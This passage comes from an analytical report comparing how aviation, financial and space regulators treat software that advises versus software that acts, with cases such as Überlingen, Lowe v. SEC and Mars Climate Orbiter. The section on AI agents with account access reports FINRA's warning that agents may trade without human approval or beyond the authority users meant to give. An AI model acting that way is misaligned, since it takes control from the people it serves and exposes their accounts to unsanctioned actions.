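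Thirty of the 71 level A objectives also require independence, which for verification means someone other than the developer does the checking. DO-178C dates from 2011 and doesn't cover AI assistants. The sensible reading is that an engineer who prompts the assistant and accepts its draft counts as the developer, so a colleague has to verify the code.

The company also needs review records, which should identify the exact version the reviewer examined, the procedure or checklist used, the result, and how any problems were handled. Other records link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The company explains in its certification plan which tools need qualification, and the FAA can ask to see the supporting data. A log showing that an engineer clicked "accept" would not be enough, because it wouldn't show what the engineer checked.

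This is a much firmer basis for lighter treatment than the developer's intention, on which US device law relies. But records can't prove that a reviewer was paying attention, because a tired engineer can tick every box on a checklist without properly checking the output.

Testing gives some protection against this, since a failed test shows up even if someone reviewed the code carelessly. The protection is weaker if the same assistant writes both the code and the tests, because both may contain the same misinterpretation of a requirement. Pothon lists a tool that turns test cases into test procedures under criterion 3, so the team must either check those procedures or qualify the tool. Volume is another worry, because an assistant can write code far faster than people can review it, and DO-178C doesn't limit how much one person may approve in a day.

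### Misleading information in the cockpit

The attitude indicator shows pilots whether the wings are level and the nose is up or down. Although the display controls nothing, FAA guidance on cockpit displays classifies misleading attitude information on both pilots' main displays as a catastrophic failure, which leads to level A.

Losing both main displays is less serious than seeing a plausible but wrong horizon, provided the standby instrument still works. Pilots who see a blank screen know that they need another source, but a wrong horizon gives them no such warning, and in cloud they may follow it into the ground. Any advisory system can likewise do more harm by giving wrong advice than by giving none.

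Engineers take pilots' ability to catch mistakes into account earlier, when they classify the failure. If the crew would notice a fault and could deal with it without too much extra work, its effects may be less severe and the software level lower. European and US guidance lets engineers assume that pilots respond correctly when the indication is recognisable and the task is reasonable. This assumption is generous, but the developer has to defend it for each failure, and a general statement that the captain remains in command does not lower the level.

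### Resolution advisories and the Überlingen collision

Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system, TCAS II, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and estimates whether they are on course to collide. If the danger becomes urgent, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, the system issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. Two equipped aircraft coordinate their advisories so that if one crew is told to climb, the other is told to descend.

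This is level 4 on the ten-level scale of automation, where the system suggests a single action, but the pilot has almost no time to examine the basis for it. The pilot also can't see the other crew's advisory.

On 1 July 2002 a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev and a DHL cargo Boeing were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed their advisory, but the Tupolev's pilots kept following the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing about the advisories. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

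German investigators concluded in 2004 that the controller had noticed the danger too late and that the Tupolev's crew had continued to descend against the TCAS advisory. They also blamed the way authorities had introduced TCAS, because the rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual gave priority to air traffic control instructions and described TCAS as an additional aid. The controller was working alone at two workstations, and maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert.

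In January 2001, before the Überlingen collision, two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS advisory to climb. The violent avoiding manoeuvre injured about 100 people. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, made it explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

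The change reduced the pilots' discretion, even though an advisory label suggests that they are free to decide. Each advisory is safe only if the other crew also follows theirs, so a pilot who uses their own judgement can make the situation worse. This case doesn't show that machines should generally overrule people, because the advisories were right that night and the people who didn't follow them had received conflicting instructions.

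Pilots have to comply with advisories almost automatically, so the safety case can't rest on them catching a wrong one. Developers generally build the TCAS II collision-avoidance software to level B. Airbus also offers an autopilot mode that flies the manoeuvre, first certified on the A380 in 2009. The same TCAS logic generates the advisory whether the pilot or the autopilot flies it. It would make little sense to hold that logic to a lower standard when a pilot is flying, since a pilot who follows the procedure will fly much the same manoeuvre.

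### Electronic flight bags

Aviation has a lighter regime for some cockpit software. An electronic flight bag is a tablet or laptop with charts, manuals and calculators. The FAA and EASA let airlines use flight bag applications without the full assurance that installed avionics need, but only if a failure would have a minor effect on safety or none. An application also cannot replace equipment that the rules require. For example, a tablet may show the aircraft's position on a chart, but pilots must not use it as their primary means of navigation. EASA's guidance allows weather applications for planning a route around a storm, but not for picking a path between storm cells, which is a job for weather radar.

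This looks like an exemption for advice, but it is an exemption for low severity. Plenty of cockpit advice is too dangerous to qualify.

Take-off performance calculators are harder to reconcile with the limit. Both authorities allow them on electronic flight bags, although an aircraft that tries to take off with too little thrust can crash. Treating a calculator failure as minor makes sense only if pilots calculate separately and catch wrong results by comparing figures.

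In March 2009 the crew of an Emirates Airbus A340 in Melbourne entered a take-off weight of 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9 into their electronic flight bag. The software worked as designed and calculated thrust and speed settings for the weight entered, and none of the crew's later checks caught the mistake. The tail struck the runway and the aircraft passed the end before it climbed away. Nobody was hurt. The crew would have relied on the same checks to catch a wrong result caused by a software fault.

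### EASA's levels of AI

EASA is developing rules for AI that depend on what the AI does and how severe a failure could be. It classifies what the AI does on a scale based on the work of Parasuraman and colleagues. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four broad levels, from 0 to 3. EASA's 2024 concept paper starts at Level 1 and splits each level in two.

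| Level | What the AI does | Authority of the human user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Not applicable |
| 1A | Helps the user gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user choose between options | Full |
| 2A | Decides or acts under the user's direction, with every step open to override | Full |
| 2B | Shares tasks with the user and makes some decisions itself under supervision | Partial |
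| 3A | Decides and acts, while the user can step in after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None |

Level 1 is what most people would call advice. EASA's examples at Level 1B include a system that proposes a radio frequency for the pilot to accept or correct. A virtual co-pilot that talks with the human pilot and redistributes tasks during the flight would be Level 2B.

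A system with several functions takes the highest level that any of them reaches, and an applicant in doubt should assume the higher level. A company therefore cannot call a product advisory just because most of its functions only advise. EASA also warns against dividing a system too finely, because a small automatic step that no user is supposed to supervise could raise the whole system to too high a level. The warning is reasonable, but it gives the applicant some influence over the level assigned, since the applicant describes the tasks.

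The border between Levels 1 and 2 is less clear than the table suggests. The concept paper states in one place that the user carries out every action at Level 1, but elsewhere it allows automatic action at that level and calls this irrelevant to the classification. It also classifies a system that configures the aircraft for landing as Level 2A, even if the pilot made the decision. A developer whose system acts after one click of approval (level 5 on the older ten-level scale) could probably find support for either Level 1 or Level 2.

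### Whether assistance earns lighter duties

An AI system's AI level and assurance level determine which of EASA's proposed objectives apply to it. The assurance level depends on how severe a failure would be. Some objectives apply to every system from AI Level 1A upwards, others only from 1B or 2A, and a few only at 2B. So if two systems could do equal harm, the one that only assists can have fewer objectives to meet.

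The concession is smaller than it sounds. Some of the extra duties at Level 2 concern work that the AI and the user share, such as communicating and reallocating tasks. A system that only displays a prediction has no tasks to reallocate, so being exempt from those duties saves its developer no work. EASA also wants the full trustworthiness analysis, including the safety and security assessments, for every application.

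Being advisory does not lower a system's assurance level either. EASA describes the AI level as "rather independent" of criticality and points out that even a Level 1A system could be safety critical. If wrong information from the system could cause a crash, it needs the level of assurance required for failures that severe.

For now, EASA excludes machine learning from the most critical airborne uses. If a system uses supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, its machine-learning parts must be at level C or lower. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, the limit is level D. These limits also apply to systems that only assist a human. Developers of ordinary systems can sometimes justify a lower level for one component because another would contain its failure, but EASA doesn't allow this within the machine-learning part.

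One provision does give more weight to the AI's role. If a developer can't fully meet the objectives on learning and explainability, EASA may expect an extra safeguard, such as a conventional backup system. The concept paper says this is more likely to be needed at higher AI levels and in more critical functions. Two equally critical systems could therefore have different safeguards because one acts and the other advises. That is defensible if the user has time to notice a mistake, but much less so when there is little time, as with a resolution advisory.

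EASA doesn't assume that users will stay vigilant. In the concept paper, it asks applicants to ensure that a system carries "no risk of creating over-reliance", but no developer could honestly promise that. EASA has since been revising its approach, and Waller's November 2025 presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, shows over-reliance moving from the ethics objectives to the human factors objectives. That seems a better place for it, because designers can test how often users accept wrong advice.

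The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to the framework for a different reason. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it says people must remain the only decision-makers and cautions against rules that could appear to give AI even limited operational authority. It also rightly wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system. But keeping every decision formally with the pilot would not make the advice safer, as the attitude indicator and TCAS show.

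### The state of the rules

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and opened it for comment for three months. It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA told Halldale that it classifies systems by their level of authority, with safety impact as an additional criterion "as with classical systems". The proposal initially limits how critical AI systems can be and bars safety-related systems from learning while in service.

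A second proposal is meant to connect these general specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation. It was due in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), but apparently had not appeared by early September, since EASA's conference paper lists only the first. On 10 September, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) described the agency as still moving toward requirements for individual domains. Until those requirements exist, developers can know in general what trustworthy AI should involve, but not exactly how the duties will apply to a flight deck or a maintenance hangar.

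In June 2026 EASA also released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper. It adds Level 3 and more AI techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August. The concept papers are not law, but EASA has already applied the first two to certification projects through special conditions, which are project-specific requirements.

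The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance has no comparable scale of AI levels. It distinguishes systems that engineers train and then freeze from systems that continue to learn in service, and it favours starting with lower-risk uses. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility should stay with the people who design and use it. The FAA's 2017 circular on airborne software has no special route for AI tools, so the ordinary criteria in DO-178C apply to the coding assistant.

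### EASA's test of unverified reliance

EASA's conference paper also extends the reasoning behind tool qualification beyond software development, to AI tools used by approved organisations such as maintenance companies and airlines. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If an organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This is a position paper, not a binding rule, but Waller's presentation lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate strand of EASA's work for 2024 to 2027.

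EASA's test applies whether the tool advises or acts. For example, a maintenance company might use AI to look for cracks in X-ray images of aircraft parts. The AI does not repair parts or ground aircraft, but if inspectors examine only the images it flags, the company relies on it to rule out cracks in all the others, so the tool should be qualified. The same principle could apply in any other sector where an organisation acts on advice that nobody has checked.

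Much will depend on what EASA means by "fully and independently". Checking a sample of the unflagged images would not be full verification. An inspector who studies every image after seeing the AI's marks has checked everything, but perhaps not independently, because automation bias can lead the inspector to repeat the AI's mistakes. A stricter procedure would have the inspector record a finding before seeing the AI's result. That would take about as long as working without the AI, so companies have a reason to argue for the looser reading. EASA's list of questions for regulators includes whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. A company that wants to avoid qualification should have to answer that question with evidence.

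## Personal recommendation: why financial law regulates advice itself

Giving financial advice brings a company under regulation, whereas calling medical software advisory can help take it out. US law generally requires firms that sell investment advice to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a state and to act in their clients' interest, even if the clients make every decision. A company that wants a lighter burden therefore avoids the word "advice" and describes its product as information, education or a tool.

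The usual reason for regulating financial advice itself is that clients can't easily check it, and the firm often earns more if they follow it. FDA's decision-support exemption likewise doesn't cover software that advises patients, so the two fields differ less than they seem to. But the financial rules mainly address conflicts of interest and the duty of care. Unlike FDA with some devices, the SEC doesn't test an adviser's algorithm before clients use it.

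### Advisers and publishers

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an investment adviser as anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about the value of securities or about buying and selling them, "either directly or through publications or writings". It also covers people who regularly issue reports on securities for pay. The definition applies regardless of who makes the final decision.

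The Act excludes several groups, such as lawyers and accountants whose advice is incidental to their profession. The most important exclusion for software covers the publisher of a "bona fide" newspaper or financial publication "of general and regular circulation".

The leading case on this exclusion is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe ran a registered advisory firm until 1981, when the SEC revoked its registration because of his criminal convictions, including one for misappropriating a client's funds. He kept publishing newsletters that told readers which stocks to buy, sell or hold. The main one had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers. The SEC sued to stop him, arguing that he was acting as an unregistered adviser.

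All eight justices who took part agreed that the SEC could not stop the newsletters. Five held that Lowe was a publisher, because Congress had meant to regulate "personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns" and had not wanted to license the press. They considered the newsletters bona fide because they were genuine and disinterested. They also found them regular enough, even though Lowe had promised two issues a month and produced eight in 15 months, because nothing suggested that he timed them to market events. The other three justices thought Lowe was an adviser but that the First Amendment's protection of free speech prevented a complete ban on publishing.

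The exclusion rests on press freedom, not on a judgement that impersonal advice is safe. A bad tip in a newsletter can reach thousands of people. Scalping means buying a stock, recommending it and selling once readers push up the price. The U.S. Supreme Court conceded that this is most dangerous in a publication with a large circulation, and the majority relied on general fraud law to deal with it.

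Lowe had also advertised a telephone hotline. A lower court barred him from giving subscribers information by phone, by individual letter or in person, and he did not contest the ban on a hotline for personalised advice. The same opinion about a stock could therefore count as publishing if it was printed and as regulated advice if it was given over the phone.

### What counts as a recommendation

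Brokers, who trade securities for customers, have their own rule, Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019. It applies when a broker recommends a securities transaction or an investment strategy to a retail customer. The SEC declined to define "recommendation". It considers whether a message could reasonably be viewed as a "call to action" and would reasonably influence an investor to trade a particular security or group of securities. The more closely the broker tailors the message to one customer or a targeted group, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation.

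Tailoring has the opposite significance in US device law, where software can match its recommendations to an individual patient and stay exempt.

Education falls outside the rule. A broker can explain diversification, compare the past returns of stocks and bonds, estimate how much income a customer will need in retirement, or describe the options in an employer's pension plan. Models that suggest a split between stocks, bonds and cash, and interactive tools built on those models, can also be education if the models follow generally accepted theory and disclose their assumptions. But the SEC warns that a suggested split gets closer to a recommendation as it becomes more specific.

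According to SEC staff in *Frequently Asked Questions on Regulation Best Interest* (2020), advising someone to open a self-directed account is a recommendation, even if the broker never suggests what to buy. An SEC commissioner noted in a speech that urging customers to take up day trading can be a recommendation even without naming a security (SEC, 2021). That could matter for an app that pushes its users to trade often.

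### When the client clicks "approve"

Financial law distinguishes advising from acting by whether the firm has discretion. A 1939 report to Congress, quoted in *Lowe*, described firms with discretionary powers as making the final decision to buy or sell for the client, and firms with advisory powers as only making recommendations, which the client accepts or rejects. About a third of the firms surveyed had discretion. The Act that followed covers both kinds of firm.

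An app that proposes a trade and waits for a tap is non-discretionary (level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation). If a broker runs the app, four obligations still apply to each recommendation:

- **Disclosure:** tell the customer in writing, before or at the time of the recommendation, the material facts about the relationship and any conflicts of interest.
- **Care:** use reasonable diligence, care and skill, and have a reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation is in this customer's best interest.
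- **Conflict of interest:** have policies to address conflicts, and eliminate some altogether, such as contests to sell a particular security within a limited time.
- **Compliance:** maintain policies and procedures for following the rule.

The customer can't waive these protections, which apply even if the customer follows the recommendation but buys through a different broker. SEC staff explain that a customer with an account can "use" a recommendation, meaning accept or reject it. The ability to reject a recommendation, which justifies an exemption in other fields, here helps bring the customer under the rule's protection. A finance professional investing personal savings still counts as a retail customer, but one who receives the recommendation on behalf of a client does not.

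Registered investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of care and loyalty that requires them to serve the client's best interest. This duty covers the whole relationship, whereas a broker's obligations apply to particular recommendations.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What the firm owes |
|---|---|---|
| Customer chooses a trade without a recommendation | Customer | Regulation Best Interest does not apply |
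| Broker recommends, customer approves | Customer | Best interest when it makes the recommendation, with no general duty to monitor the account |
| Adviser recommends, client approves | Client | Fiduciary duty throughout the relationship |
| Adviser trades without asking | Adviser | The same fiduciary duty, now covering trades the client never saw in advance |

The client's approval therefore matters most for brokers. A broker who takes discretion over an account may owe a fiduciary duty under state law, and the SEC cites court decisions that support this. For advisers, the SEC proposed a rule that, according to the law firm Dorsey, would have treated discretionary authority as custody of the client's assets, even where the adviser couldn't transfer them to anyone else. The SEC withdrew the proposal in 2025.

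At least one legal definition could apply when a customer's approval is only nominal. Under the Securities Exchange Act, investment discretion includes making the decisions for an account even though another person is responsible for them. Read literally, this could cover an app whose users approve every trade within seconds. Applying it to ordinary customers would be a big step, though, because many clients of human advisers also agree to whatever their adviser recommends.

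### A robo-adviser, a ranking app and a chatbot

A robo-adviser asks a client about age, income, goals and tolerance for losses, then chooses a portfolio and trades to maintain it. This is the clearest of the three cases because the company that runs it is an investment adviser with discretion and owes its clients a fiduciary duty, whoever wrote the software. In 2022 three Schwab companies paid $187 million to settle SEC charges over a robo-adviser that kept part of clients' money in cash. The SEC found they hadn't disclosed internal analyses showing that this would leave clients worse off in most market conditions.

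The law is less settled on how much a robo-adviser must know about its clients. A short questionnaire may miss a large debt or a coming divorce. Massachusetts regulators suggested in 2016 that a fully automated service might be inherently unable to meet a fiduciary's obligations, but the SEC has allowed such services to register and operate. The client's agreement can limit the service to, for example, one retirement account, which also limits what the adviser needs to ask.

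How the law treats an app that ranks funds for one user depends on who runs it and where the ranking comes from. If a broker's app lets customers sort funds by fee or past return, the customer chooses and the app is probably a tool. If it takes the user's age and goals and returns a list of funds to buy, the list is probably a recommendation. The brokers' self-regulator made much the same distinction for websites in 2001.

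An independent developer isn't subject to Regulation Best Interest, which covers only brokers. It may be an investment adviser, though, because it is paid to advise a particular person on securities. It would struggle to claim the publisher's exclusion for a ranking tailored to that person. Cases between personal advice and general publishing are harder to classify. For example, an app could give everyone the same scores but reorder the list according to what each user has clicked on. The user never supplied a goal and the developer never said the top fund was suitable, but the order is personal and people tend to choose from the top.

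A general chatbot is the hardest case. A paying subscriber might describe their savings, ask what to buy and receive the name of a fund. The answer is specific and tailored, and the provider gets paid. The provider could argue that it sells a general-purpose service and isn't in the business of advising on securities. It could also claim to be a publisher, since anyone can subscribe and the answers may be disinterested.

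The publisher argument seems the weaker of the two. *Lowe* protected communications that were "entirely impersonal", and a reply composed for one person's finances is closer to the forbidden hotline than to the newsletter. But the majority also associated advisers with relationships of trust between people, and noted that the SEC had shown no individual interactions and no authority over subscribers' money. A court could rely on either part of the opinion. Adding "this is not financial advice" would not settle the matter, because the definition of an adviser depends on what the provider does and is paid for.

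A user could get identical answers from a chatbot and have very different legal protection depending on who provides it. If the provider isn't an adviser, it owes the user no fiduciary duty, and anyone who loses money would have to rely on general law such as the rules against fraud. If a broker puts the same chatbot in its own app, the broker is responsible for any recommendation the chatbot makes.

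### The SEC's withdrawn rule on steering investors

On July 26, 2023, the SEC proposed a rule on brokers' and advisers' use of predictive data analytics and similar technology, including AI, in their interactions with investors. The rule would have applied whether or not a firm had made a recommendation. According to the law firm Vedder Price, the aim was to stop firms from using the technology to influence investors' behaviour in ways that benefited the firm and harmed the investors. Firms would have had to evaluate their technology for conflicts of interest (Swan and Appelman, 2025, *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals*). They would also have had to eliminate any conflict that put the firm's interest first, or neutralise its effect.

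The proposal would have filled a gap. A broker's app might detect that a customer trades more after evening alerts and send more of them. A broker that earns money from each trade gains from the extra activity, even though no alert names a stock to buy. Under Regulation Best Interest, someone has to show that the alerts amount to a call to action, whereas the proposal would have required only that the firm used the technology to influence the customer and had a conflict of interest.

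Industry groups objected to the proposal's breadth. Its definition of covered technology began with any "analytical, technological, or computational function", according to *SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations*, a law firm's summary, and critics feared that it would include ordinary spreadsheets and calculators. 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration* reports that the Insured Retirement Institute, a trade association, complained of "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens". Firms also argued that existing duties already dealt with conflicts. Breadth was the stronger objection, since firms would have had to review a lot of harmless software. Existing duties deal well with conflicts behind a recommendation, but the proposal addressed a different gap.

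The SEC withdrew the proposal on June 12, 2025, along with 13 others. Its withdrawal notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), commits the agency to issuing a new proposal if it returns to the subject. Even if adopted, the rule would not have covered a chatbot company that was neither a broker nor an adviser. It also would have done little about honest mistakes, because a firm with no conflict of interest can still use a bad model.

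### Advice, guidance and targeted support in the UK

For most authorised firms in the UK, investment advice is fully regulated when it is a personal recommendation. A firm makes a personal recommendation when it recommends a step involving a particular investment and either presents that step as suitable for the customer or bases it on the customer's circumstances. Guidance explains the options and leaves the customer to choose.

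Firms that fear crossing the line into advice tend to give only generic information, which is of little help to customers. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Supporting consumers' pensions and investment decisions* (2025) estimates that the markets for advice and guidance underserve about 23 million people. In response, the regulator introduced targeted support, a category between advice and guidance that began on April 6, 2026. A firm defines a group of customers with common characteristics and designs a suggestion for that group. For example, a pension provider might suggest slower withdrawals to people of a certain age who are drawing down their savings quickly.

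Firms need a new permission to offer targeted support. *FCA confirms targeted support framework under PS25/22*, Lovegrove's account for the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, places the regime just short of a personal recommendation. According to Investment International (2025), the firm must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the support will leave the customer in a better position than no support. This test is modest, because a suggestion can be better than doing nothing and still be worse than what a full adviser would have recommended.

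Like *Lowe*, the UK regime imposes lighter duties on firms when advice is less personal. It shares the weakness that a badly designed suggestion affects everyone in the group. But the UK approach seems better for software that advises many people at once, because it keeps the middle category under supervision, while US law leaves the publisher outside the Advisers Act entirely.

A language model that explains a suggestion the firm has already designed could probably stay within the new category. But if the customer mentions a mortgage and a sick parent, and the model adjusts the suggestion, the firm may have given a personal recommendation without any employee noticing. In December 2025 the FCA also promised to "consolidate, simplify and clarify" the boundary between advice and guidance, according to an article on Mondaq.

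### Models that inform bank decisions

Guidance for banks on model risk instead covers the models banks use themselves. It treats a model's influence on decisions as a source of risk even if an employee always makes the final decision. For 15 years the main US document was the Federal Reserve's letter SR 11-7. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other bank regulators on April 17, replaced it.

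The new guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models, which may result from decisions based on their output. How much scrutiny a model deserves depends partly on its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the output matters to business decisions, measured for instance by the size of the loan portfolio it affects. Purpose is what the model is used for, and a model for managing financial risk or meeting a regulatory requirement is generally more material. A bank also considers the model's complexity, assumptions and data quality. A model that only produces a forecast for a committee can therefore deserve more scrutiny than one that automatically approves small transactions.

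Banks should normally validate a model before first using it, then compare its outputs with what actually happens. The Federal Reserve also recommends "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and standing in the organisation to get changes made. A nominal reviewer lacks almost exactly these qualities. But the guidance applies them to review of the model, so a loan officer could still accept individual results without scrutiny.

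The revision weakened the guidance in practice. The revised guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, though regulators can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. It also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", leaving each bank to choose suitable controls. It therefore covers a bank's traditional default model but not a language model that reads the same borrower's file and writes a recommendation. This difference is hard to justify by risk, since the language model may be less predictable. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

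### AI agents with access to accounts

Securities regulators have so far applied their existing rules to AI agents, which can take a series of steps on a user's behalf. FINRA, the industry body that regulates US brokers, first discussed the risks of agents in its annual oversight report of December 9, 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA warns that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority the user meant to give. It considers its rules technologically neutral and suggests that firms think about where to put a "human in the loop", but it does not specify where.

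Most brokers' use of generative AI was still internal at that point, most commonly to summarise documents. FINRA has since spoken to firms about agents, and *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, by FINRA executive Ruppert, lists trade execution agents among the types firms are beginning to explore. These agents analyse the market, form a strategy and place trades, with varying amounts of human oversight. Ruppert adds that the article creates no new requirements or interpretations. The SEC has been similarly reluctant to write special rules. In October the director of its investment management division told advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (The Professions Cloud, 2026).

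Existing rules work tolerably well when the broker or adviser supplies the agent, because that firm already owes duties to the customer. They work much less well when customers connect another company's agent to their brokerage accounts. The broker can argue that the agent's orders are the customer's own, so Regulation Best Interest doesn't apply. The agent's developer can argue that it sells general-purpose software and isn't in the business of giving advice. If both arguments succeed, the customer has given software full discretion over an account, and neither company owes the duties a human adviser would owe when making a suggestion.

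In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, to explain the agency's view of brokerage and investment advice through AI agents. They raised brokers' responsibilities and AI developers' accountability, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

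## Command authority: decision support in space operations

Software in a spacecraft control room may calculate an engine burn and show it to a controller, who sends the command, or it may have command authority and send the command itself. The main NASA and European standards base their software requirements first on what could happen if the software went wrong. They don't lower those requirements solely because a controller has a chance to catch a mistake before it leaves the ground.

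NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of an error in ground software that had no command authority. The software gave navigators thruster data in pound-force seconds when they expected newton-seconds, so every figure was too small by a factor of 4.45. People planned the course corrections and sent the commands. Some navigators noticed that the data didn't quite agree, but nobody found the cause in time, and the spacecraft flew far too low into the Martian atmosphere.

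### NASA's software classes

NASA's software engineering rules, NPR 7150.2, sort software into six classes according to its purpose.

| Class | Type of software | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Human-rated space systems | Flight and ground software essential to a crewed mission |
| B | Other space systems and large aircraft | Command systems and flight dynamics for a robotic spacecraft |
| C | Mission support and major research facilities | Mission data processing, trend analysis |
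| D | Basic science and engineering | Engineering design tools |
| E | Design concepts and early research | Prototypes |
| F | Business and general computing | Office systems |

A program that calculates flight dynamics data can be in class B, the same class as the system that transmits the commands. Trend analysis software is usually in class C, which has fewer requirements.

Projects also decide whether each component is safety-critical. NASA treats the class and this decision as a pair that sets the minimum requirements, and safety-critical software can't rank below class D. Under NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022), software is safety-critical if it meets any one of five criteria:

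- it causes or contributes to a hazardous condition or event
- it controls or mitigates such a condition or event
- it controls safety-critical functions
- it limits the damage if a hazardous event occurs
- it detects and reports a potentially hazardous state and takes corrective action

The project must be able to trace its answer to a hazard analysis, a study of what could cause harm and what would prevent it. According to NASA's *SWE-205*, a handbook page on applying the test, assurance staff then confirm that tests cover all of the component's code. They also check that its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the code, is 15 or lower. Developers who miss either target must explain why in a risk assessment.

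### Ground software that only supplies data

None of the five criteria mentions advice, or data that people use to make decisions. But in an earlier standard, NASA (2013) counted software as safety-critical if it processed data or analysed trends leading directly to safety decisions, such as when to cut the power to a wind tunnel. A note added that this applied whether a human or the system made the decision, and to all software that acquired, altered, stored or transmitted the data.

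NASA cancelled that standard in June 2020 and merged its contents into the current one, reducing the number of requirements. It dropped the criterion on data and narrowed another. The 2013 version covered software that "detects, reports, and/or takes corrective action", while the current version replaces "and/or" with "and". A developer could now argue that a monitoring program that only reports a hazard does not meet this criterion.

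That argument should fail, because the first criterion still covers anything that contributes to a hazardous condition. If a ground display freezes on yesterday's pressure reading for a propellant tank, and the controller therefore doesn't vent the tank, the display has contributed to the hazard. NASA's list of software causes that a hazard analysis should consider includes stale data, misleading information and warnings that appear too late for anyone to intervene. The NASA handbook tells projects to ask whether software processes or displays data used for safety-critical decisions, and names mission operations support systems as places where safety-critical software can occur.

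So the test applies to ground software that only supplies data if the hazard analysis traces a hazard to it. The old wording was better because engineers could tell from it where to look. Under the current wording, an engineer who leaves a trend-analysis tool out of the hazard analysis may never apply the test to it.

The 2013 standard did ease the requirements for advisory software, but only after a project had found the software to be safety-critical. The project then graded how much control the software had. Autonomous control went in the top category, while software that only generated safety data could go no higher than the second. For a hazard of moderate severity, the top category scored 2 and the second scored 3, and NASA wanted more analysis and testing for lower scores. The present five-part test has no such scale.

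### European criticality categories and autonomy levels

European space agencies and companies write common standards through the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS). Its software engineering standard (ECSS, 2025) covers the ground segment as well as the spacecraft and launcher. Under a companion standard on product assurance, ECSS-Q-ST-80C, software falls into one of four criticality categories, depending on how severe a failure of its function would be and whether a "compensating provision" would prevent or limit the harm.

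| Worst consequence of the function failing | No compensating provision | With a compensating provision |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of life | A | B |
| Critical, such as loss of the mission | B | C |
| Major degradation of the mission | C | D |
| Minor degradation of the mission | D | D |

A compensating provision can be hardware, other software or an operational procedure. A project might therefore describe the controller's check of each command proposed by an advisory system as a procedure, and move the software down one category. But the related dependability standard requires the project to demonstrate that the provision works and that there is always enough time for it. Checking a proposed burn against figures from the same program would be a poor compensating provision. Recalculating the burn with separate software would be much better, although that software then needs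 the category that matches the harm it is meant to prevent.

ECSS grades autonomy elsewhere, in its standard on spacecraft operability, ECSS-E-ST-70-11C:

| Level | How the spacecraft carries out its mission |
|---|---|
| E1 | Under control from the ground, with limited functions on board for safety |
| E2 | By running a schedule of operations that the ground planned in advance |
| E3 | By adapting its operations to events on board |
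| E4 | By planning its own operations to reach goals set by the ground |

A system's autonomy level does not by itself change its criticality category or the assurance work that category requires. An E4 planner that could lose an afternoon of observations may be category D, while an E1 command system that could lose the mission may be category B. Autonomy matters indirectly, because a controller's procedure cannot count as a compensating provision if the spacecraft acts before the ground can respond.

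The scale is also a poor guide to whether a person decides anything. It describes how work is split between the spacecraft and the ground, so a spacecraft would be at E1 whether a controller typed each command or a ground computer sent them all automatically.

### Deciding whether to dodge

In everyday collision avoidance, some operators take advice and others let software act. The US Space Force tracks tens of thousands of objects in orbit and warns operators of predicted close approaches. Each warning gives the expected time, the positions of the two objects and the uncertainty in those positions.

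Software turns this into a probability of collision. If the uncertainty is the same in every direction and large compared with the objects, the probability is roughly

P ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where R is the combined radius of the two objects, d is the predicted miss distance and σ is the standard deviation of the uncertainty. For two objects with a combined radius of 10 metres and a predicted miss of 200 metres, the result depends heavily on the quality of the tracking:

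| Uncertainty (σ) | Probability of collision | Above 1 in 10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | About 1 in 20,000 | No |
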